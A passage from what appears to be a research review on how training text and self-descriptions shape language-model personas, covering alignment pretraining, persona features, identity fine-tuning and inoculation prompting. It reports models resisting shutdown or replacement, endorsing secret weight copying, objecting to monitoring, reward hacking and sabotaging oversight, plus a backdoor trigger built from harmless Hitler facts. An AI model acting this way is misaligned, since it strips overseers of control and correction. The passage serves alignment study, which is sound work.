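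With this method, the harmless datasets produced misalignment rates of 5.88% and 4.52%. Gupta and colleagues compare these with the 4.01% reported in earlier work for a model trained on insecure code. So a model fine-tuned on texts about dangerous AI could reach a rate of about 5% simply because the texts are unusual. To rule this out, a study needs comparison texts that are equally unusual but unrelated to danger.

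The harmless datasets don't clearly count against the persona account. An assistant that keeps announcing unpopular tastes is expressing a personality, so training on those conversations may change its character too. Judges can also mistake crude language for malice, so someone should read the 54 misaligned answers from that model before treating them as evidence of a loss of alignment.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish evidence of what a model does, what its behavior leads to, and why it behaves that way. Claims about why require interventions and tests of rival explanations. The steering and projection experiments include interventions, which much of the work in the field does not, but there are still few tests of rival explanations. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions when the possible harm is great, but they object to presenting that evidence as settled.

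One of their experiments suggests how to check what a direction represents. They applied two existing deception probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to honest text that resembled deception. Both probes flagged at least 87% of the answers in which the model was being openly sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", or reciting an actor's line, but fewer than 36% of translations and paraphrases of deceptive lines. The probes were mostly responding to false statements and role-play, whether or not anyone was trying to deceive.

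Researchers could test a persona direction the same way, by having an ordinary assistant translate a threat, quote a villain or summarize a novel about a murderous robot. If the direction represents the Assistant's own character, its activation should stay low throughout. The toxic persona feature might well fail this test, since quotations from morally questionable characters activate it most.

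## Training models on text about dangerous AI

Before a model is trained to be an assistant, it is trained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction, news about chatbots and papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. If a model infers the Assistant's character from evidence, this text is some of the earliest evidence it gets. Two teams have trained models on extra text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI to see whether it changes the models' behavior. Vetter and colleagues instead looked for the kinds of web text that activate persona features inside a model.

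### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner hypothesizes in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that training a powerful model to predict a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. The proposed mechanism is that a model learns in pretraining what to expect from different kinds of speakers, then draws on what it learned about AIs when told to answer as one. In terms of Bayes' rule, text about AI would change P(character), the model's starting estimate of who the Assistant is.

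One commenter doubted that this would matter for long, because a highly capable AI would rediscover deception however clean its training data was. Turner replied that the hypothesis is about what a model tends to do, not whether it knows about deception. Another commenter suggested a narrower version, in which a model that has already done something bad keeps misbehaving because it is now playing the part of a misaligned AI. Turner added a disclaimer that the remedy lies in how developers train AI, and that pessimists about AI should not stop sharing their opinions.

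Turner has since called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more skeptical. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group says that pretraining affects a model's alignment much less than post-training does, and points out that Claude 4 behaves much more like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be than like the Terminator.

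Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has connected the hypothesis to persona features. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that he takes the SAE results as a sign that emergent misalignment involves misaligned personas. He expects the problem to get much worse if models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because pretraining text seems far more negative about such AIs.

### A controlled test in pretraining

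In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues report the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text, and another got web text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. Other models got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, in which the AI either behaved well or misbehaved. In the main versions, these documents made up about 1% of the training text.

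The test has 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety. For each of these, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in each direction, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training text.

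The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The post-trained models had the system prompt "You are an AI assistant."

| Text about AI in training | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
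| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Misaligned AI, last 1% only | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Aligned AI, last 1% only | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

Documents about aligned AI lowered the base model's rate from 45% to 9%, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate only from 45% to 51% when they were spread through training, and made no difference on the textbook questions. They had a much larger effect when they were used at the end of training, although the late versions used only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

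Random guessing would pick the misaligned option half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The 73.5% from late training and the 67.9% on questions with no matching documents are better evidence that training a base model on text about misaligned AI makes it choose misaligned actions.

The filtered model's score of 31% suggests that ordinary web text about AI does harm, but the difference between it and the model trained on ordinary text can't be attributed to frightening text in particular. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, using terms that ranged from "Skynet" to "RLHF", a standard training method, and it caught a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. The filtered model was therefore trained on little text about AI of any kind. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to pick whichever option came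 first. Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders, so this tendency pulls its score toward 50%.

How closely the training documents resemble the test seems to matter a great deal. In a separate experiment, Tice and colleagues used long stories about good AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than short documents written to match the test scenarios. Too much of the stories' text may have been plot and scenery. The short documents may also have taught the models which option to choose in a certain kind of dilemma, without changing much else.

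### What remained after post-training

Every model then went through the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model whose earlier training had included text about aligned AI throughout still chose the misaligned option much less often than the ordinary model, 12% of the time compared with 41%. Further training on 730 million tokens of harmless questions and code left these differences largely in place.

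The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout also ended up better than the ordinary model, at 27%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. Only the models trained on such text late in training stayed worse than the ordinary one, by about six points, or about ten without the sentence "You are an AI assistant". Each version was trained only once, so nobody knows how much these figures would vary across repeated runs.

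That sentence is a small self-description, and its effect differed between models. Adding it raised the ordinary model's rate from 35% to 41% on the article questions and from 29% to 39% on the textbook questions, but raised the filtered model's rate by only about one point on each. The hypothesis predicts this difference, because the filtered model had learned little about AIs that the sentence could bring out. However, the pattern is suggestive at best, because the sentence made no difference to the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout, and it lowered the rate from 44% to 30% in Llama 2 7B, an older open model that Tice and colleagues also tested.

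A personality questionnaire offers some evidence on whether the documents changed the model's character. It included questions such as how to answer a user who wants to destroy a rival's business in revenge. Base models trained on documents about aligned AI scored lower for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but the documents had little effect on broader traits such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences. Tice and colleagues conclude that the documents may have had a fairly narrow effect on personality. This is only weak evidence against a change of character, because a dangerous AI might be agreeable.

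The other result comes from fine-tuning the four main models on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned and chose the misaligned option far more often than before on the questions about AI. No version of the pretraining text consistently protected them. The model whose pretraining included documents about aligned AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. If those documents had made a misaligned character harder to elicit, this model should have been more resistant.

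### The same documents in a larger model

Tice and colleagues tested their models mainly on two-option questions that resembled the documents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents in a larger model and on a wider range of tasks. Tomek Korbak and colleagues started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions:

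- One trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, or about 340 million tokens.
- One trained on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI.
- One skipped this stage.

All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, coding and question-answering tasks. Korbak and colleagues left out safety training, which might have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

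As expected, the version trained on text about aligned AI did best on Tice and colleagues' questions, and the version trained on text about misaligned AI did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned option much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The differences mostly disappeared in seven chat tests, which included tests of compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use, and sabotage of oversight, as well as 150 questions on topics such as the model's own goals and preferences. On five of the seven, documents about aligned AI and documents about misaligned AI gave similar results. Documents about aligned AI gave the better result in a blackmail scenario, and documents about misaligned AI gave the better result on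 a benchmark of concern for human well-being.

On all seven tests, both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither set of documents. The blackmail scenario is especially relevant because Anthropic traced Claude's blackmail to internet text about evil AI. In OpenAI's model, extra text about misaligned AI did not make blackmail more common, and probably made it rarer. Anthropic's explanation could still be right, since all three versions had already been trained on ordinary web text, which includes stories about evil AI. But the result is evidence against the simple idea that every additional story about a bad AI makes a model worse.

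In the agentic tests, the models were given tasks in which they could secretly break rules, underperform on purpose or cheat on impossible coding problems. No version did consistently better, and the average scores did not differ significantly. The version trained on text about aligned AI had the best score for not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but the worst for checking long documents.

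Korbak and colleagues suggest that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the model, which may have helped it learn good behavior from reinforcement learning. That would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that early documents about misaligned AI led to better behavior after post-training. The documents may instead have made the model better at recognizing tests, which Korbak and colleagues did not check. Neither explanation requires the model to have taken on a different character.

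The comparison also lacks a control for the extra training. The third version skipped that stage, so 340 million tokens on an unrelated subject such as gardening might have improved the chat scores just as much. The close match between the other two versions is more informative, because they were trained on the same amount of text in the same forms, but the AIs described in that text behaved differently. Still, Korbak and colleagues tested only one type of document. They acknowledge that more documents, different ones, or the same ones earlier in training might have a more lasting effect.

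Text about AI could also change what a model learns from its own bad behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that reward hacking, or earning a high score by cheating, could lead to broad misalignment. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character removed this effect. In Bayes' rule, such documents would change P(*y* | character, *x*), and so how strongly cheating suggests a bad character. A test that only compares behavior right after training on the documents could miss this change.

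### What kinds of web text activate persona features

Vetter and colleagues studied persona features, which neither Tice and colleagues nor OpenAI did. They took features that had caused misalignment when added to a model and searched for the text that activates them. They sampled one million web documents in equal numbers from 24 topics. For each of 23 features in the four open models, they averaged the feature's activation over each document's tokens and examined the 1,000 documents with the highest averages.

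Many of these documents were about villains, often on fan pages about fictional characters. Others were about domination and control, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who presented violence as self-defense. The sarcasm and jailbreak features responded more to a way of writing or arguing than to a subject. Sarcasm features were active on mocking text about almost anything, and jailbreak features were active on text about getting around many kinds of restrictions.

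AI was not among the recurring themes. The clearest exception is the Gemma 3 feature labeled "AI Colonization Briefing", which responds to science fiction about AI, space colonies and dystopias. Training on bad medical advice, which has nothing to do with AI, raised only 20 other features more than this one. Subtracting the feature suppressed misalignment, but adding it to a model trained on good advice produced only 4.38% misaligned answers, the lowest rate among the nine Gemma 3 features that caused misalignment. Gemma 3's strongest feature, the one for "evil" jailbreaks, had the clearest villain profile. In these models, text about human and fictional villains seems more closely tied to misaligned personas than text about AI.

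The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so Vetter and colleagues searched an open collection of web text instead. Their results show what kind of text activates a feature in the trained model, but the feature may have formed from something else.

### From web pages to an assistant's answers

If a feature formed from stories about villains, training on such stories might strengthen it and misalign the model. Vetter and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its features, presenting each document as the assistant's answer to "Tell me about this". The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. The models also began writing text that looked like web pages instead of answering questions.

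They then tried to make the documents more suitable for an assistant. For three of the features, they filtered the top 50,000 documents for quality and harmful content, had a language model write a matching question for each, and kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version, GPT-4o mini removed menus, adverts and other web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the other, it wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration. The table gives results for Gemma 3 27B, trained on 1,000 examples with the same settings throughout.

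| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents that activate the feature | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Synthetic pairs based on those documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Random human-written documents | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic pairs based on random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The human-written documents never produced much misalignment without also making many answers incoherent, up to 83% of them in Llama. The synthetic pairs caused clear misalignment in both Gemma models, though less than the 25% to 35% that Gemma 3 reached after training on bad advice. Pairs based on documents that activate Gemma 3's villain feature also misaligned Gemma 2, which gave 10.83% misaligned answers after training on them.

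Synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect, so the subject matter contributes something beyond the format. Across both Gemma models, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with pairs based on the selected documents. This comparison may exaggerate the role of the persona features, because the selected documents had also gone through a filter that favored harmful content, while the control documents were apparently a plain random sample. Documents chosen only for harmfulness would make a better control. The answers also came from only eight questions and one training run per condition, so the team's calculation understates the statistical uncertainty.

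Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may bind a persona formed in pretraining to the assistant role, rather than teach the model a new one. A web page about a cruel man teaches the model about cruel men, while a question followed by a cruel answer in the assistant's turn is evidence that the *assistant* is cruel. On this view, the synthetic pairs work because they put a character the model already knows in the assistant's place.

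This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' documents could change a base model's choices even though they weren't written as questions and answers. The documents were about AIs, and the test prompt described the model as an AI, which connected them to the assistant's role. Nothing similar connects villains on fan pages to that role. If this is right, a text about dangerous AI should affect an assistant more than the same text about a dangerous person.

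There are also more mundane explanations. Text written by a language model is probably easier for another model to learn from, and Tice and colleagues' documents were synthetic too. The human-written documents also made the models so incoherent that any misalignment may have gone uncounted. Those documents still contained the assistant's turn, so format alone can't explain the difference. The story-imprinting experiments are also a problem for the binding account, because third-person stories about human characters passed traits to the Assistant without placing those characters in its role. Vetter and colleagues propose training on human-written questions and answers about the same subjects, which would separate the effect of format from that of machine-written prose.

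### Persona features and text about AI

None of these studies measured persona features while varying text about AI. Tice and colleagues varied the text but measured character only with a questionnaire. OpenAI reported only behavior. Vetter and colleagues measured features but varied text about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* lists the question of which pretraining text shapes personas as future work.

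*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest, but it studies descriptions of the people who use AI. It compares Qwen3-32B with a prosocial and an antisocial version of the same model, using existing directions for 275 roles and 240 traits. The experimenters combined these into one persona direction and moved the original model along it toward each altered version, by up to twice the distance between the two models. The amount of money the model transferred changed by at most nine cents. Moving the altered versions back toward the original had just as little effect. So if researchers measured a shift in persona after training a model on text about AI, they would still need to test whether the shift drives the behavior.

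Tice and colleagues have released their models, which are well suited to such a test because they share an architecture and differ mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

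## Training models on statements about themselves

Text about AI in general can change a model's behavior only if the model connects the text to itself. Training a model on statements about itself removes that step. In the experiments below, researchers train a model to give new answers to questions about its own nature, then test it on something those answers don't cover, such as whether it would agree to be shut down. Which behaviors change is a clue to how the self-description takes effect. If it activates a general misaligned persona, the model should also misbehave on unrelated questions, but if the model draws conclusions from the description, only behavior relevant to those conclusions should change.

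### Claiming to be conscious, or superhuman

AI assistants usually deny being conscious. In *The Consciousness Cluster*, James Chua and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious. *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model's outputs also included objections to having its reasoning monitored, statements that being shut down would sadden it, requests for lasting memory and more autonomy, and claims that it deserved moral consideration. None of these opinions were in the training data. The same training had smaller effects on two open models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

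Chua and colleagues got most of these results by asking the models for their opinions. They also gave the models documents to edit, including terms of service and a proposal to monitor models' reasoning, to see whether the models would add clauses or soften the text. They describe the models as still "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks.

This doesn't look like the malicious character that appears after training on insecure code. A simpler explanation may be that the model makes a Bayesian inference about who would claim to be conscious. In human writing, people who call themselves conscious usually also mind dying and being watched, so the claim is evidence of those opinions but hardly of malice. The opinions still matter for safety, because even a polite model might weaken monitoring it dislikes. Another explanation requires no inference. Developers train assistants to deny having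 feelings, and the same habit may shape what they say about shutdown, memory and autonomy. Training that weakens the habit on one subject could then weaken it on all of them.

Ishikawa and colleagues rewarded five small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, for answering questions such as "Do you fear death?" as if they had feelings and a will of their own. They trained a second set with the reward reversed, which made the answers colder and more machine-like. Because the training questions ask directly about death and self-preservation, the experiment can't show that such opinions arise unprompted, but it does measure side effects on ordinary tasks. In 81.4% of the comparisons, the expressive models did better than the machine-like ones or less than 2% worse. All five expressive models were slightly less accurate on a test of common misconceptions, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, and slightly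 more likely to give the correct answer when the user had offered an opinion. So a large change in how a model talks about itself can leave most of its other behavior nearly unchanged, at least in models this small.

A claim to be superhuman might have worse effects, since fiction about superhuman AI is so often about disaster. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* describes a test of this. Using 600 question-and-answer pairs per condition, the experimenters fine-tuned the same three models as Chua and colleagues to claim to be artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a follow-up, the models claimed to be superintelligent. The experimenters then put the models in scenarios with tools, where they could resist shutdown, protect their goals, copy themselves elsewhere or undermine oversight. The experimenters report broad, unintended shifts. These scenarios are closer to real conduct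 than a survey of opinions is. But self-interested machines in fiction also do these things, so a model could do them because it had inferred what AGIs are like. Bad medical advice from the same models would be better evidence of a generally villainous persona.

*Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes a model trained on synthetic documents to believe that advanced models count as moral persons in 2027, a claim about a class of AI systems to which it might belong. In a scenario about the welfare of AI models, the trained model argued with the auditor, called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to survive shutdown. In other scenarios, which raised moral conflicts between humans and AIs less directly, it mostly behaved like the original model. Putting the claim in a prompt was also effective. A persona should persist across settings, but this behavior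 appeared mainly where the new fact was relevant, so it looks more like the model applying a belief than taking on a new persona.

### Five definitions of "I"

The sharpest test of whether behavior follows the content of a description comes from Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. They didn't change what qualities a model claims to have. They changed what it takes the word "I" to refer to, using five definitions:

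- *Weights*: the model is its exact trained parameters and ends when no copy of them exists.
- *Instance*: it is one running process and ends when that process ends.
- *Family*: it is the whole line of related models and ends when none is left.
- *Goal*: it is its objective, whatever that may be, and ends when no system pursues it.
- *Preference*: it is its stable preferences and ends when nothing has them any more.

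For each definition, Hao and Ho prepared 1,200 short dialogues in which a user asks about the model's identity and the assistant answers according to that definition. They filtered out every statement of a preference, desire, intention, value judgment or experience, and had a separate model check the result. They then fine-tuned five open-weight models on each set, which gave 25 variants.

In the main test, an operator proposes to replace or end one of the five things, says that performance won't suffer, and leaves the decision to the model. The table shows the five models' average rejection rate for each proposal, calculated from Hao and Ho's results for individual models.

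| Proposal | Untrained models | Variant that identifies with it | Other four variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the parameters and delete every copy | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| End the running process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Retire the model family | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Replace the objective | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Replace the preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

In Hao and Ho's table, resistance to changes to a variant's own "I" was 18 to 43 points higher than in the untrained models for the first three definitions, the same for Goal and 6 points lower for Preference. Their text instead says that it was between 8 and 52 points higher for every variant. Those figures are close to the gap between each variant and the other four, which is probably what they measure.

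The comparison with the untrained models is also limited because they already rejected nearly every change to their preferences, which left that rate little room to rise. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, often refused to decide, so its rates for three of the five proposals come from 12 or fewer answers out of 64. When gpt-oss-120b is excluded, the Goal variants rejected a new objective about 16 percentage points more often than the untrained models, while the Preference variants still matched them.

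The training clearly changed what a model protects. Resistance was lower than before training in 14 of the 20 combinations in which a variant judged a change to something it did not identify with. The drop was clearest in the Family variants, which rejected deletion of their parameters 5% of the time, compared with 53% before training, and replacement of their preferences 41% of the time, compared with 97%. A villainous persona that wanted to escape human control wouldn't become more willing to have its preferences replaced. The Instance variants fit this pattern less well, because they also became more protective of the model family and of their objective, neither of which is part of the process they identified with.

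In a second test, the models chose which three of six things to carry over into a new deployment. The Weights variants put the exact parameters first in 90% of responses, compared with 5% for the untrained models. The Family variants almost never kept an archive of earlier versions, which is a poor stand-in for the family itself. When Hao and Ho reworded the option as the current model series, including its planned successors, the Family variants kept it 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the untrained models. One would expect choices to depend on the exact option offered in this way if the model were reasoning from the definition.

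The definitions specify when the model ends, but not that ending is bad. The model has to add that judgment itself, perhaps because nearly all the characters it learned in pretraining want to go on living. On this reading, the model already tends to want to continue, and the training changes what it counts as continuing. This requires a character that wants to continue, but the character needn't be malicious.

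### Copies and successors

Four of the five definitions allow the same self to exist in several places at once. The fifth, Instance, limits the self to one running process. When Hao and Ho described an identical deployment running elsewhere, the Weights, Goal and Preference variants called it "me" in 70% to 83% of responses. The Family variants did so in 39%, and often described both deployments as parts of one family. The Instance variants never called it "me", and the untrained models almost never did.

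The models' decisions were consistent with these answers. The four groups that could have copies agreed to be shut down and replaced by the identical deployment 74% to 95% of the time, but agreed to an unrelated replacement only 13% to 52% of the time. The Instance variants turned down both. So the Weights variants, which had resisted the deletion of their parameters, mostly accepted it when the same parameters would survive elsewhere.

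The same four groups approved making a useless extra copy of themselves in 42% to 53% of responses, compared with 15% for the untrained models. These figures are averages across models, and Gemma changed in the opposite direction. Untrained Gemma approved the copy 69% of the time, while its variants did so 3% to 12% of the time. Across models, the variants also became more willing to copy an unrelated system, which the untrained models never approved. Some of the rise therefore reflects a greater tolerance for copying in general.

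Hao and Ho also had the models configure their own successors. Untrained models chose a successor that takes its instructions from the operator 96% of the time. The Family, Goal and Preference variants chose one trained to see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of responses. The scenario leaves the decision to the model and includes no instruction about which successor to choose, though Hao and Ho describe choosing a continuation as going against the operator's instruction.

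In another successor test, the Family, Goal and Preference variants nearly always passed on the thing they identified with. Most of this effect may be an opinion about what any successor should inherit, rather than a drive to continue themselves. When Hao and Ho repeated the test on three of the models with the successor of an unrelated system, these variants kept the predecessor's family, objective or preferences in 80% to 93% of responses, compared with 93% to 97% for their own successors.

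All these results come from models choosing between listed options in a single message. No model had tools or access to its own weights, so approving a copy doesn't show that a model could or would make one. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, on a small set of templated dialogues, and they don't know whether the effects would survive further training. The agreement among five models from different developers partly makes up for these limitations, except where Gemma shows the opposite effect.

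### A villain's identity from harmless facts

None of those definitions describes a bad person. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave a model a villain's identity using training data that never described a villain. The data mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose harmless answers match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. No single answer identifies him, but few other people would give all 90. The 90 questions also asked for answers in a distinctive format.

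GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for the special format, it answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues used the same data to test whether a system prompt during training could prevent this. When trained without such a prompt, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in the special format, and it gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

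This is good evidence for the first link in the chain. The model inferred a person from scattered facts, then inferred from that person opinions that none of the facts contained. But a villain was the correct inference here, so the result doesn't show whether a less definite description, such as "a dangerous AI", also leads to one.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, got the same kind of result without training. They put harmless facts about Hitler into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change was sudden, and at around six facts the model identified as Hitler half the time.

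Bayes' rule predicts a sudden change. Suppose that each fact multiplies the odds in favor of Hitler by the same factor *r*. If the odds are even after six facts, the probability after *n* facts is:

P(Hitler | *n* facts) = 1 / (1 + *r*^(6 − *n*))

With an invented value of *r* = 10, the probability is about one in a million before the first fact, 9% after five facts, 50% after six and 91% after seven. The steepness of a measured curve gives *r*, and the midpoint then gives the starting probability, so an experiment of this kind could estimate the missing P(character) for malice. The estimate would be rough because real facts overlap and differ in weight.

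Because the change is sudden, a null result from one short description is weak evidence that descriptions don't matter. A description equivalent to three such facts might have no visible effect, even if one equivalent to six would change the model's whole manner.

### Identity prompts

Prompts can also set what "I" refers to. Raymond Douglas and colleagues did this in *The Artificial Self* (2026), which Hao and Ho consider the closest work to theirs in outlook. By Hao and Ho's account, Douglas and colleagues used system prompts to tell models that they were, for example, a running instance, a set of weights, a persona, a lineage or a collective. They then measured the effect on a misalignment task and asked the models which identity they preferred. They argue that changing where a model draws the boundary of its self can alter its behavior as much as changing its goals.

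Unlike "you are a malicious assistant", the prompt "you are your weights" doesn't sound like an order. If such a prompt changes how a model behaves when someone threatens to delete its weights, the model has presumably used the description as information about itself.

A simpler prompt can also have large effects. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, studied word associations that favor a model's own name. Models without a stable idea of which model they were didn't show the strong preference the team had found earlier. Telling each model its true identity brought back the preference, along with a strong association between its name and the word "me".

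Under the persona selection model, favoring whatever bears one's own name is a very ordinary human trait that a model could learn from almost any character in its pretraining data. Neither the prompt nor the result suggests malice. As with the definitions of "I", the description determines what the model favors, but the tendency to favor things that bear its name comes from elsewhere.

### Playing a role and changing beliefs

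The experiments so far measure only what a model writes, so they don't test whether a description shifts its activations along a persona direction. The nearest evidence from activations comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which measured a different direction that separates true statements from false ones.

Sturgeon and colleagues gave models the identities of 15 historical characters, ten real people such as Darwin and five typical figures of their eras. They then collected statements that each character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. If the model really takes on Darwin's worldview, these statements should move toward the true end of the direction that separates true statements from false ones. For comparison, they also made misaligned models by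 the usual fine-tuning on narrow bad data, and measured statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The shift is measured on a scale from 0 (the average false statement) to 1 (the average true statement). The other columns show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

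| Training | Shift toward "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Full character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow bad data | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on 300 in-character answers, the model identified as its character 98% of the time, but it still represented the character's mistaken beliefs as mostly false and usually gave them up when challenged. System prompts and lists of biographical facts, in the style of Berczi and colleagues, also changed what the model wrote but had little effect on the direction that represents truth. A model can therefore adopt an identity quite thoroughly in its answers while still treating it as a role.

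Emergent misalignment moved the direction much further. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. If so, telling a model that it is dangerous could make it act dangerous convincingly without the internal change that comes with training on bad advice. But the two groups of models were tested on different false statements, and claims about atrocities may move more easily than claims about the ether. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction may track how plausible or coherent a statement is. And a character could be malicious without holding any false beliefs, so this direction can't substitute for a persona direction.

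Full character training is the method most relevant to self-description. It starts from a short written account of the character, trains the model to prefer answers that fit it, and finishes by training the model on the character's descriptions of itself. The resulting model defended its beliefs about as firmly as the misaligned one, but its shift was less than half as large. The training also included many examples of the character's behavior, so the result can't be attributed to the self-descriptions alone.

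Sturgeon and colleagues also found that training rotated the truth direction itself, a problem that anyone trying the same experiment with a persona direction will also face. When they located the direction again in the trained models, its cosine similarity with the original was about 0.58 after training on bad data and 0.40 after full character training. A direction taken from the original model may therefore no longer represent the same concept once the model has learned a new identity, and measuring along it could miss a real change of character. To address this, they refitted the direction in each trained model and compared it with the original.

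## Telling a model it is malicious while it is trained

Researchers can also put a description in a model's prompt during training and remove it afterwards. When the training examples contain bad behavior, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example usually makes the model turn out better than training without that prompt, a technique called inoculation prompting. If hostile descriptions simply made models hostile, the model would be expected to turn out worse.

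### Requesting the bad behavior during training

Two teams introduced the technique in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, examples of reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music. They trained one set of models on the plain data and another on the same data with the "malicious, evil assistant" sentence as the system prompt, then tested both without that prompt. The inoculated models gave far fewer misaligned answers on all three datasets but still showed the narrow behavior they had learned, such as writing insecure code.

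*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used training data that taught a useful skill along with a specific bad habit. Most of their prompts requested the habit or stated the false rule behind it. The last column shows how closely a prompt's tendency to bring out the habit before training correlated with how well it inoculated the model.

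| Model | Habit in the training data | What the prompt asked for or stated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, Mixtral | Code that passes only the visible test | Code that fails on other inputs | 0.57 (Mixtral) |
| Llama 3 8B | Scoring restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | That such reviews have higher scores | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2B | Agreeing with the user's math answer | Behaving as if the answer is correct | 0.57 |
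| Qwen 2 7B | Toxic replies to Reddit posts | A mean and disrespectful reply | 0.69 |

The best prompts reduced the habit in every setting, and the models still learned most of the skill. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

### Permission to cheat

Reward hacking matters more in practice than insecure code because models can learn it in ordinary training whenever a test is easy to cheat. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the broad misalignment it can cause, using reinforcement learning environments from Anthropic's production training. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

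A prompt that permits cheating has much the same effect as one that calls the model evil, so the hostile wording is probably not what protects the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that permission breaks the association between reward hacking and misalignment that the model learned in pretraining.

*Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general prompts like this one worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific prompts for the best results in fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues' general prompt is an exception, perhaps because it targeted broad misalignment instead of one particular habit.

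### Why a hostile prompt might protect a model

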